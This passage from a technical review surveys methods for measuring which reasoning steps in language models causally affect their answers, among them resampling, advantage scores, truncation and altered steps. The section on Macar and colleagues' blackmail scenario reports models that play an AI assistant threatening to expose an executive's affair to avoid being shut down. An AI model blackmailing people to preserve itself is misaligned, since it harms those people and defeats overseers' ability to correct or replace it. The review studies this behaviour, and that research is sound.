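The similarity threshold is a bigger concern. Bogdan and colleagues set it at 0.8 because that was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so it splits the replacements in half but has no special connection to meaning. A small embedding model would probably rate "419,424 + 6 = 419,430" and the same sum with one wrong digit as very similar. The filter would then discard the rollout as a restatement, even though an arithmetic slip could show that the calculation is important. This would lower the scores of calculations in particular. Bogdan and colleagues do not report testing how the ranking changes with the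 threshold.

Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and found the same pattern. However, they used the same ten problems, and both models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The ranking may not hold for other kinds of reasoning, since the problems were few, all mathematical, and all selected because the model's answers to them varied.

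Some evidence already suggests that it doesn't hold everywhere. Du and colleagues measured how much each step changed the probability of the model's eventual answer, without a similarity filter. In correct traces from Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode on, expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most likely to matter, as in *Thought Anchors*, but so were calculations. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may make more arithmetic errors than one with 14 billion, in which case getting a calculation right would affect the answer more often. The studies also differ in how they divide and score the text, so model size is only one possible explanation.

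### Effects of one sentence on another

The same rollouts show how a sentence changes what the model writes later. Bogdan and colleagues defined the importance of sentence S for a later sentence F as

P(F appears, given S) − P(F appears, given a replacement that differs from S)

F counts as appearing if any sentence in the rollout has a similarity of at least 0.8 to it. The value is positive if S makes F more likely and negative if S makes F less likely. The formula counts only replacements that differ from S, but the paper's pseudocode omits that condition, so it would give smaller values where the model often restates S.

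In one of the incorrect traces, the problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the 488 pages of a book. The model counted 187 fours and 98 eights and subtracted to get 89. The correct answer is 90, because the model counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49.

Stating the difference of 89 added 0.24 to the probability that the model would next remark on how large it seemed. That remark added 0.32 to the probability of a sentence proposing to go through each step again. Much later, a decision to recheck the hundreds place added 0.41 to the probability of the sentence giving the final answer. Other links were negative. Adding up the count of fours in an orderly list reduced by 0.22 the probability that the model would later recheck the hundreds place. This summary contained the mistake, and its tidiness seems to have made the model less likely to check.

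These values measure total effects. They can show that stating the difference led to a round of checking, but not whether the later checks depended directly on that statement or only on the doubts that followed it. Bogdan and colleagues estimated direct links by blocking attention to a sentence and re-scoring the existing text.

### Ideas that come back

Even after a sentence is replaced, its content can still appear later in the trace. In the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied in *Thought Branches* (October 2025), this happened often enough to hide differences between types of sentence.

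In the scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock that day. The chief executive is on a plane and can't be reached. The model can accept the shutdown, argue against it on business grounds, try to deceive someone, or threaten to expose the affair. Macar and colleagues collected traces from four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and labeled each sentence by its function, such as planning what to do, identifying leverage over Kyle, or expressing self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

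All these types had roughly similar scores on ordinary counterfactual importance. If an experimenter replaces a sentence about the affair giving Alex leverage, the email about the affair is still in the prompt, so the model can make the same observation a few lines later.

Macar and colleagues therefore measured how hard an idea is to remove, which they call resilience. They replace the sentence, let the model write a new continuation, and search it for the sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they replace that sentence too and continue from there. They stop when nothing in the continuation is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survived.

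They then defined a second score, counterfactual++ importance, which measures the change in outcomes when the content is absent from the entire continuation. It requires even more sampling than the ordinary score, which already requires enough to be an obstacle. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that the ordinary score takes hundreds of rollouts per prompt and proposes predicting the scores from the model's activations instead.

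Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience and the lowest counterfactual++ importance of any type. The model dropped them easily, and dropping them hardly affected whether it resorted to blackmail. Plans and statements about leverage were harder to remove and had more effect on that outcome. Macar and colleagues also inserted handwritten and resampled self-preservation sentences into traces, and both kinds had close to zero effect on the rate of blackmail.

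Counterfactual++ importance has a selection effect because it keeps only continuations in which an idea never appears. Once the model has decided to write a polite farewell, it doesn't need to discuss leverage, but it can hardly threaten Kyle without doing so. Continuations that never mention leverage will therefore tend to be peaceful, even if mentioning it has little effect on the decision. This may partly explain the high scores for leverage and for plans, some of which simply announce the threat.

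The result for self-preservation is more secure. The same selection effect should, if anything, raise its score, since traces that end in blackmail seem more likely to mention survival. The labeling rules also assigned any plan that emphasized survival to self-preservation instead of planning, so the category scored lowest despite including some sentences that one would expect to be influential.

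The experiment shows that writing these statements doesn't make blackmail much more likely, but the model could still be acting to preserve itself. The prompt describes the coming shutdown in several emails. If the prompt gives the model the same motive in every rollout, removing a sentence that expresses the motive would change nothing. Macar and colleagues call their finding a null result from a text-only method and don't treat it as definitive evidence about whether self-preservation plays a role. All the traces also came from a single scenario.

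### Why inserted sentences have less effect

The handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted barely changed the rate of blackmail. They also inserted sentences written by a different model and sentences the same model had written in another context. Both kinds also had small and inconsistent effects compared with resampled sentences. The pattern was similar when they inserted sentences at random positions instead of important ones.

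They suggest that a model treats an inserted sentence as an error and then ignores or overrides it. It may do so because the sentence is unlike its own writing or because the sentence is irrelevant at that point. Their data support the second explanation, since sentences that the same model wrote in another context had little effect.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, could tell when their reasoning traces had been altered. They changed half of the traces, for example by adding an irrelevant step, deleting the second half of a trace, or replacing the whole trace with another model's. They then told the model that its trace might have been modified and asked whether it had been. Most results were only slightly better than the 50% expected from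 guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Without the warning, the models performed at chance.

The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own traces than changes to another model's, which suggests that they don't recognize their own style of reasoning. Napa and colleagues then told each model that its trace had been altered and how, and asked it to find the altered step. On one set of exam questions, the models located an irrelevant insertion between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but their accuracy for a deleted or paraphrased step was in the low single digits.

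This makes it less likely that the models in the blackmail scenario rejected insertions because someone else had written them. But it doesn't settle how the models handled insertions, since a model could give less weight to an unlikely sentence without being able to report anything unusual.

A simpler explanation is that the resampled sentences were more specific. Many of the handwritten ones were generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." In one trace, the model was considering whether Jessica, the woman Kyle was seeing, might have his passcode. The resampled expression of doubt, "However, that's speculative", referred to that idea, and the model moved on to a different plan. Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write insertions. These still had less effect than resampled sentences, so it is not enough for a sentence to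 be probable. None of these tests compared equally specific sentences from different sources.

The advantage of resampled text also varies between tasks. Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH problems, judging whether the nearby text had changed. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text just after them 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones, which reverses the pattern in the blackmail scenario. Handwritten sentences also changed the model's plan more often, 64.7% of the time compared with 55.1%. A remark such as "Is this the right approach?" makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation, which may be why the model responded to it.

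### Many small effects

In some decisions, no single sentence matters much. Macar and colleagues studied one such case, in which Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés and varied the candidate's apparent race and gender, focusing on Black women versus White men, where earlier work had found the largest difference in interview rates. The model wrote similar sentences across traces, so the researchers clustered them and estimated how much each kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview.

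Most effects were no larger than a few percentage points. The most consistent came from a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate, which raised the interview rate for every résumé, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. A remark that one candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points. Macar and colleagues report that describing candidates as overqualified generally counted against them, but their tables are less consistent. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. Effects of about one point are hard to distinguish from noise. At an interview rate of 50%, getting the standard error of a difference down to one point takes about 5,000 rollouts in each condition.

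Resampling was still useful because relying on correlation alone would have identified the wrong sentences. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the outcome.

Macar and colleagues then asked whether the sentences could explain the difference between the two groups of candidates. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview were somewhat more common in traces about Black women. The correlation between a sentence's effect and its relative frequency was 0.25, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

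A separate regression predicted each decision from the candidate's group and the presence of 16 kinds of sentence. It attributed an average of 77.5% of the group difference to the sentences, and the result was significant for five of the eight résumés. This larger figure is weaker evidence of cause because the regression did not use resampling. If the candidate's identity inclined the model toward a decision before it wrote anything, that inclination could affect both the sentences and the decision, and the regression would attribute its whole effect to the sentences.

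Hints in a prompt also had a gradual influence. Macar and colleagues took the beginning of a trace written with a hint that suggested an answer, attached it to the same question without the hint, and let the model continue. They repeated this with longer and longer portions of the trace to measure how much of the hint's effect the text carried by each point.

The longer the portion, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was gradual, with no single turning point. A ranking of individual sentences in such a trace could give every sentence a low score, although together they lead the model to a different answer. Traces written with a hint also differed in wording, with "Wait", which often introduces a reconsideration, appearing 30% less often.

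## Measuring how much a step changes the chance of an answer

Some researchers measure how much each step raises or lowers the probability of one particular answer, because KL divergence doesn't show which answer a step made more likely. Du and colleagues call the change in probability the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

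### Value and advantage

Treat the question and the text so far as a state, s, and the next step as an action, a. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the chosen answer and 0 if it doesn't. The value V(s) is the probability that a rollout from s earns the reward. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same probability once the model has added step a. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

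The Q-value of a step is also the value of the state where the next step begins, so an experimenter needs only one batch of rollouts at each boundary between steps.

In the geometry trace described earlier, the self-check that uncovered the sign error was step 305. That step raised the value from about 0.52 to 0.94, so its advantage was 0.42. The similar self-check at step 220 had an advantage of zero.

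The figure of 0.52 includes rollouts where the model writes the same check again. Suppose this happens 30% of the time. The other 70% of rollouts must then succeed 34% of the time, because 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.34 = 0.52. The success rate with the check would therefore be 0.60 higher than with its alternatives, although the check's advantage is only 0.42. Du and colleagues prove that the formula given earlier for single tokens also holds for whole steps, so the advantage here is 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. They did not measure the gap between a step and its alternatives, because that requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same.

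The advantages in a trace add up to its final value minus its starting value, since the values in between cancel. If a model has a 95% chance of reaching an answer before it writes anything, its steps can add at most five percentage points in total, however long the trace.

A step's measured advantage also depends on the choice of reward. Rewarding correct answers shows which steps helped the model solve the problem. Rewarding rollouts that match the original trace's answer, right or wrong, shows which steps led the model to that answer, and Du and colleagues use this reward for most of their analysis. The two rewards are the same when the original answer is correct, but when it is wrong they can give a step advantages of opposite sign. In the page-numbering problem, where the model answered 89 instead of 90, the miscount of the fours would probably have a positive advantage when the reward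 is for matching the model's answer and a negative one when it is for the correct answer.

### Separating real changes from noise

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answer each problem ten times with reasoning mode off. They drew 50 rollouts at every step. At a true probability of 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.10. Comparing estimates from neighboring steps would therefore reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per step.

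Long traces make the problem worse. In a trace of 300 steps, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 15 steps even if none of them had any effect. A stricter test can require the change to be significantly larger than 0.1, which is close to the rule Ko and colleagues used to find cliff tokens. This test still flagged at least one step in 14% to 25% of simulated responses in which nothing changed. The number of steps found also depends heavily on how large a change the test requires. When Ko and colleagues raised their base threshold from 10 percentage points to 20, the number of cliff tokens fell from 709 to 202, and at 40 points it fell to 80.

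Du and colleagues instead assume that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. They use an algorithm called PELT to divide each trace into level segments that fit the rollout counts closely, with a penalty for every extra boundary. They set the penalty so that the algorithm would find a boundary in at most 2% of simulated traces that had none. Pooling the rollouts within a segment makes the estimates much more precise. A segment of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts, which reduces the standard error to about 0.014.

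A step counts as consequential if it lies at a boundary and passes two further checks. The jump must have at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1, and the data must place it at exactly one step. Of the 17,310 boundaries the algorithm found, 10,061 passed the first check and 7,563 passed both. The median jump among those was about 0.31.

The table compares this procedure with the stricter test, with and without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the test when a trace has many steps. The ranges cover traces from the three models and a fourth set from the smallest model with its reasoning mode on.

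| Method | Unchanging traces with a false label | Jumps of 0.15 found | Jumps of 0.2 found | Jumps of 0.3 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change points | 0.01–0.04% | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% |
| Separate test at each step | 14–25% | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% |
| Separate tests, corrected | at most 0.2% | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% |

The simulations share the method's assumption of level segments, so their results somewhat favor it. Real data also support the method. When Du and colleagues used half of the rollouts to choose consequential steps, 97% to 99% of those steps met the same criterion in the other half, compared with only 10% to 36% of steps chosen by separate tests. The assumption of level segments also fits the flat curves that Bigelow and colleagues found between forks.

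The method is less reliable when the value changes gradually. In simulations where the value rose steadily over five steps, it labeled a single step as consequential 81% of the time, although no single step was responsible. Real traces showed signs of such gradual changes in 2% to 13% of cases, most often with the reasoning mode on. If many steps each have a small effect, the method will usually label none of them. In their study of résumés, Macar and colleagues handled small effects by pooling results across traces instead of along one trace. They ran one rollout at each sentence of 500 traces per version of a résumé.

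### How many steps matter

Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the smallest model's steps on five of the benchmarks and 2.3% on the sixth, or a little more than one per response. With the reasoning mode on, the figure was about 0.5%. The method misses about half of jumps of 0.15, so the true share of steps that change the answer's probability by over 0.1 is probably higher.

In correct responses written without the reasoning mode, expressions of uncertainty and checks of earlier work were most often the consequential steps. In incorrect responses, the consequential steps were most often statements of the final answer. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often invents a wrong answer at the end instead of building toward it. They also used the labels to test whether other language models could identify consequential steps from the text.

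Responses to easier problems were less likely to contain a consequential step, while nearly all responses to problems from AIME, a difficult competition, contained at least one. This is largely expected, because if a model almost always solves a problem, its chance of a correct answer starts near 1 and no step can raise it much.

### How the value changes over a trace

Du and colleagues also sorted whole traces by the shape of their value curves. They call a value high if it is confidently above 0.5, which with 50 rollouts means at least 32 successes. The value can be high throughout or never high. It can rise from low to high, either gradually or with one step making at least half of the climb. It can also start high, dip and recover, or reach a high level and then fall from it.

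With correct answers as the reward, turning on the smallest model's reasoning mode raised the share of its traces that were high throughout from 24% to 61%. Without the reasoning mode, the share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. Nearly all of the increase came from traces that would otherwise never have been high. The comparison slightly favors the reasoning mode because the researchers had limited computing power and dropped traces of more than 600 steps, which were 19% of the total. Even if none of the dropped traces had been high throughout, the share would have been about 49%.

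Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning and scale help mainly by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". Their measurement does not fully support this. The value at the first step is the chance that the model will answer correctly after writing the whole trace, so a high value means that the model will probably find the answer, but it may not have found it yet. A model that needs thousands of tokens of calculation to solve a problem could still have a value near 1 at the start if it nearly always gets the calculation right.

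When the reward was for reaching the model's own wrong answer, the chance of that answer was rarely high from the start. It started high in 1% to 3% of traces without the reasoning mode and 12.4% with it. With the reasoning mode on, the chance rose gradually in 59% of incorrect traces and suddenly in 24%. Without it, sudden rises were somewhat more common than gradual ones. The change-point method handles gradual rises worst, so its labels are probably least complete for incorrect traces produced with the reasoning mode on.

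All the results for the reasoning mode come from one model with 1.7 billion parameters and three of the six benchmarks. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the same value, which they call potential, for six models of up to 70 billion parameters. They used AIME problems, with 128 rollouts at each point. They prove that potential rises on average over correct traces, but it rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct traces, depending on the model. Between 36% and 62% contained a sharp rise, and between 5% and 41% contained a sharp drop, often because the model had tried an approach that didn't work out.

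The chance of success sometimes rose sharply at steps where a person would not expect it to. In a problem about a woman who walks to a coffee shop, a small Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for her walking speed, but this barely raised its chance of success. The chance rose more when the model substituted that speed into an equation it already had and finished the calculation. In another trace, the chance stayed near zero until the model guessed the correct answer at the end.

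These reversals limit one way of saving computation. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search that repeatedly splits a solution and stops examining any segment whose two ends have nearly the same chance of success. The search is guaranteed to find every important token only if the chance of success moves almost entirely in one direction. Otherwise, a rise and a fall within a segment can cancel out, and the search can miss the tokens that caused them.

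Following one answer also hides what happens to the others. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the full distribution of answers for 16 models. They distinguished failures in which the correct answer was never the most likely from failures in which it led for a time and then lost its lead. Models with similar accuracy could have quite different proportions of the two. Traces from the same model on the same benchmark also varied more than the averages of different models did, which is a reason not to judge a model from a few traces.

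### Adding a cue to the prompt

Researchers often test whether a trace discloses what influenced it by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions the hint. Du and colleagues used advantage to test whether any step still mattered with the hint present. They chose 100 online posts about personal conflicts. Readers had overwhelmingly judged the author of each post to be in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, in reasoning mode, judged each post twice, once as written and once with an added sentence stating that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong.

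The cue raised the share of answers siding with the author from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, and the share of steps that were consequential fell from 5.0% to 1.4%. In one trace with the cue, the value stayed close to 1 throughout, even when the model cited the expert's opinion and concluded that the answer should therefore be B.

The drop appeared both on posts where the cue changed the answer and in the 37 cases where the model had sided with the author even without the cue, so the cue seems to have made the model more certain as well as changing some of its answers. In the five cases where the model's answer went against the cue, the two sets of responses had about the same number of consequential steps, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

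Du and colleagues suggest that a cue often makes the outcome of the reasoning nearly certain in advance. The text could still have influenced the answer. Because the cue is present in every rollout, the model can replace a missing argument for the expert's view with another. When Macar and colleagues moved hinted traces to prompts without the hint, the text did shift the model toward the hinted answer. They used a different model and chose 40 exam questions on which the hint was known to work, so the two results can't be compared directly. But they are compatible, because text can transmit the effect of a cue even if each step has almost no advantage while the cue remains in the prompt.

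### Advantage, KL divergence and necessary steps

Du and colleagues prefer advantage to the KL scores of Bogdan and colleagues because it shows the direction of the change and avoids the problems with irrelevant answers and scarce replacements described earlier. The two measures can rank steps differently even when there are only two possible answers. A step that raises one answer's probability from 90% to 99% has an advantage of 0.09 and a KL divergence of 0.14. A step that raises it from 50% to 70% has an advantage of 0.20 and a KL divergence of 0.09. The second step ranks higher by advantage but lower by KL divergence, which is sensitive to rare answers.

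Like the single-token scores, advantage is close to zero for a step that the model almost always gets right, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. Suppose the model evaluates one part correctly in 99% of rollouts and then always reaches the right answer, but reaches it only 10% of the time when it gets that part wrong. The advantage of the correct step is then 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009, which is too small to detect with 50 rollouts.

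The score also depends on which model writes the rollouts. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which proposes advantage as a training reward, notes that a capable model may succeed equally often before and after a step that only restates the question. A step that a weaker model needed could also score zero if a stronger model wrote the rollouts. Du and colleagues therefore used the original model for all their rollouts.

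*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) scores each step separately for dependence, which is how strongly later reasoning depends on the step, and progress, which is how much the step raises the log-probability of the correct answer. The progress score is closer to a forced answer than to advantage, because the model does not continue its reasoning before the score is computed.

Du and colleagues argue that a score of zero for a necessary step is not a mistake, because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the answer. Such a score is reasonable for finding where an outcome was decided, but it doesn't show whether the model used a result it had written down. Testing that for a nearly certain step requires changing the text by hand.

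## Altering or deleting steps and asking for the answer at once

An experimenter can test whether a model used a number it wrote down by changing the number and seeing whether the answer changes too. This works even if the model would almost always have written that number. Many of these tests also take little compute, because the experimenter stops the trace after the change and asks for the answer immediately, so the model writes a few tokens instead of thousands.

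### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied four tests of this kind to a 175-billion-parameter chat model. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its traces averaged only four sentences.

In the truncation test, researchers cut the trace after each sentence, asked the model for its answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the full trace. In the inserted-mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there before answering. In a third test, a model reworded the beginning of the trace, and in a fourth, the researchers replaced the whole trace with dots.

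In one example, a model is asked what 5! equals. It writes out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and multiplies to get 120. If the answer depends on that written multiplication, it should change when the experimenter cuts the trace before the product, changes 120 to 100, or replaces the multiplication with dots, but not when the experimenter rewrites "×" as "times".

The model's answers with and without the trace differed more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order by how often inserted mistakes changed the answer. Rewording the trace barely affected accuracy and dots didn't improve it, so the benefit of a trace came neither from its exact phrasing nor from the extra computation alone. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning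 more often than the larger model did.

In these tests, how much a trace influenced the answer did not always match how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet truncating them changed the answers more than on any other task except AQuA.

### Forced answers in longer traces

Later studies repeated the truncation test on reasoning models, whose traces are far longer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On exam questions that mostly require recall, answers forced near the start of the trace already tended to match the final answer. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, forced answers started close to chance and improved gradually. The same model's answers can therefore depend little on the trace for easy questions but substantially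 for hard ones.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely by task. Its choice of software tool changed in about 2% of traces, while its answer to mathematics problems changed at least once in about 80%. For GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, the mathematics figure was 90%.

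Across all tasks, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed. Many of the earlier changes were brief. On mathematics problems, the forced answer switched and then switched back within a few sentences about three to six times per trace, depending on the model.

Such flips complicate a larger estimate of wasted steps in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took correct traces from four reasoning models and found the shortest opening portion of each after which the model gave the right answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, an average of 61% to 93% of the steps came after that point, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces.

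The first correct forced answer counted even if the next one would have been wrong. The shortest portion tested was one step, so the experiment can't separate that step's contribution from what the model could have answered with no trace. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same portions instead, only 31% to 60% of the steps were unnecessary. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the harder problems, the estimate fell from 91% to 31%. The model that wrote the trace could often answer correctly from a short opening, but much of the information it needed was evidently not in the text.

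Steps that rarely affect the answer can still prevent occasional errors. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens, and accuracy fell by 8.6%.

### Mistakes that the model can correct

The results of the inserted-mistake test also mean something different for reasoning models, because these models often check their work. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a correct trace, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, which is not a reasoning model, the alteration led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K's school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU's exam questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high, since human annotators found such errors in 24% of a random sample, compared with 44% according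 to the automatic labels.

Jia and Mu conclude that a trace has more influence when the task is harder for the model. Their best evidence comes from within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of edit stayed the same. The error rate there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts.

A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, followed the mistakes much less often, at rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% on the three sets. It may have ignored the altered step or read it closely enough to reject it. The final answer is unchanged either way, although the step influenced the model only in the second case. Jia and Mu had a language model sort such cases for Gemma, and the share classed as silently ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded the sorting model's instructions.

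The effect also depended on the kind of edit. On arithmetic problems with several steps, changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while inserting a misleading statement did so 18.6% of the time. On tasks that involved counting objects or evaluating logical expressions, changing a number had slightly less effect than inserting a misleading statement.

A wrong answer after an edit could also come from general disruption rather than the altered content. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ruled this out by making each edit point to a specific wrong answer. Qwen3-4B followed a chain of made-up facts and wrote down each name it reached. When they swapped one of these names for another, the model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time.

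They then left the text alone and replaced only the internal vectors at the name's position, which produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. They conclude that editing text overstates how much the model relies on a step. But part of the gap may exist because they replaced the vectors at a single layer, so the layers below it still had access to the original name. The tasks were also pure lookups, in which each name determines the next, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary reasoning.

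### The True Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combined altered steps with forced answers to give each step a True Thinking Score. (These are not the Zhao and colleagues who blanked tokens' internal vectors.) They call steps that affect the answer "true thinking" and steps with almost no effect "decorative".

The program first forces an answer after the complete trace. This is the reference answer, y*, whether or not it is correct. To score a sentence s, the program discards everything after it and alters the numbers in s by a random amount between 1 and 3, up or down. If s contains no numbers, the program deletes it. The program also makes a second version of the earlier text in which it has altered the numbers in the same way. It then forces an answer in all four combinations of original and altered text and records the probability of y* each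 time. With C for the earlier text and a prime marking altered text, the score is

necessity = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a shop has left after it opens 12 boxes of 8 and gives away 6 pencils. The model writes that 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 6 = 90, then repeats both calculations in one sentence as a check. The probabilities of the answer 90 in this table are invented.

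| Earlier text | Check as written | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Numbers altered | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The score is (0.04 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.28. The check is barely necessary because the earlier text already contains 90, but it often corrects the answer when the earlier text is wrong. If the model ignored the check, the 0.62 might be 0.12 instead, and the score would be 0.03. Necessity would be 0.04 in both cases, so it could not distinguish them by itself.

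The score uses absolute values, so a step that leads the model away from y* counts as much as one that leads it toward y*. The score measures how strongly the model reacts to a step, so a high value doesn't mean the step helped.

The May 2026 revision of Zhao and colleagues' paper covers eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. On problems from MATH, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, the largest of them, scored 0.005 or less, meaning that the two differences averaged at most half a percentage point. Nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored that low. In traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

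Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but under the sorting rules, almost anything with digits or an equation counted as a calculation, and such sentences are common in mathematics. The result therefore doesn't show that calculations are especially likely to be decorative.

### Deleting low-scoring steps

If low-scoring steps don't affect the answer, deleting them shouldn't lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B, deleted some of them, and gave the model the shortened trace. Accuracy on MATH stayed largely the same when they deleted the lowest-scoring half, but fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps.

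The score therefore helps identify which text the model needs to produce its answer. However, the highest-scoring steps probably include many that state a result, and a shortened trace that keeps those steps gives the model most of what it needs. Deleting a random half would be a stricter baseline than deleting the top half.

They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces from which they had deleted the lowest-scoring half. Its average trace on MATH became one-third shorter, falling from 732 tokens to 488, and accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but 488 is 67% of 732. On GSM8K, traces became one-fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. A model that learns to write shorter traces may solve the problems somewhat differently, so these results don't show that the deleted steps had no effect in the original traces.

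### The steering test

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether they could make the model use a step it had ignored. They averaged the internal vectors at the ends of steps scoring at least 0.9, subtracted the average for steps scoring zero, and added the difference to other steps at one layer.

The first test used cases where the model had answered correctly despite an altered step. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, adding the vector made the answer wrong in 49.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% for a random vector of the same length. The second test used cases where an altered step had misled the model. Subtracting the vector, which was meant to make the model disregard that step, corrected the answer in 69.2% of cases, compared with 30.2% for the random vector.

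The contrast was much weaker for a distilled Llama model. On the same problems, the vector made 14.0% of correct answers wrong, against 5.0% for a random vector, and corrected 54.2% of wrong answers, against 47.9% for the random vector. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best.

For the Qwen model, the result is good evidence that the score tracks something internal. The vector came from a different set of competition problems, so it isn't specific to MATH, and it also increased the model's attention to the altered step. But in the first test, any wrong answer counted as a success, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane required the specific wrong answer that the altered step implied. If high-scoring steps tend to state a result, the vector may also partly represent whether a step states one.

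### Other reasons for a low score

A step labeled "decorative" may still contribute to the answer, because a low score has at least four other possible explanations. First, the edit may have missed what matters. In one example from the paper, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the check changed the probability of cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion, with either version of the earlier text. But the earlier text ended with "cot x", which contains no numbers, so the program would have left it in place. The sufficiency test is meant to show whether the check can supply the answer when the earlier text does not, but here the earlier text still supplied it.

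Asking for the answer at once also favors late steps. Suppose that halfway through a hard problem, a forced answer has a 0.1% chance of being y*. Altering the latest step can't lower that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points, even if the step contains the idea that will solve the problem. Most steps of a long solution may come before the model has much chance of giving y*, so this alone could produce many of the low scores on AIME. In the problem about binary digits, forcing answers likewise failed to reveal the turning point that Bogdan and colleagues found by resampling.

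The evidence on position fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, but when Jia and Mu altered a step and let the model continue, earlier alterations did more damage. Altering a step a quarter of the way through the trace led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% at three-quarters. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two papers used different models and tasks, and an early mistake has more text after it to affect.

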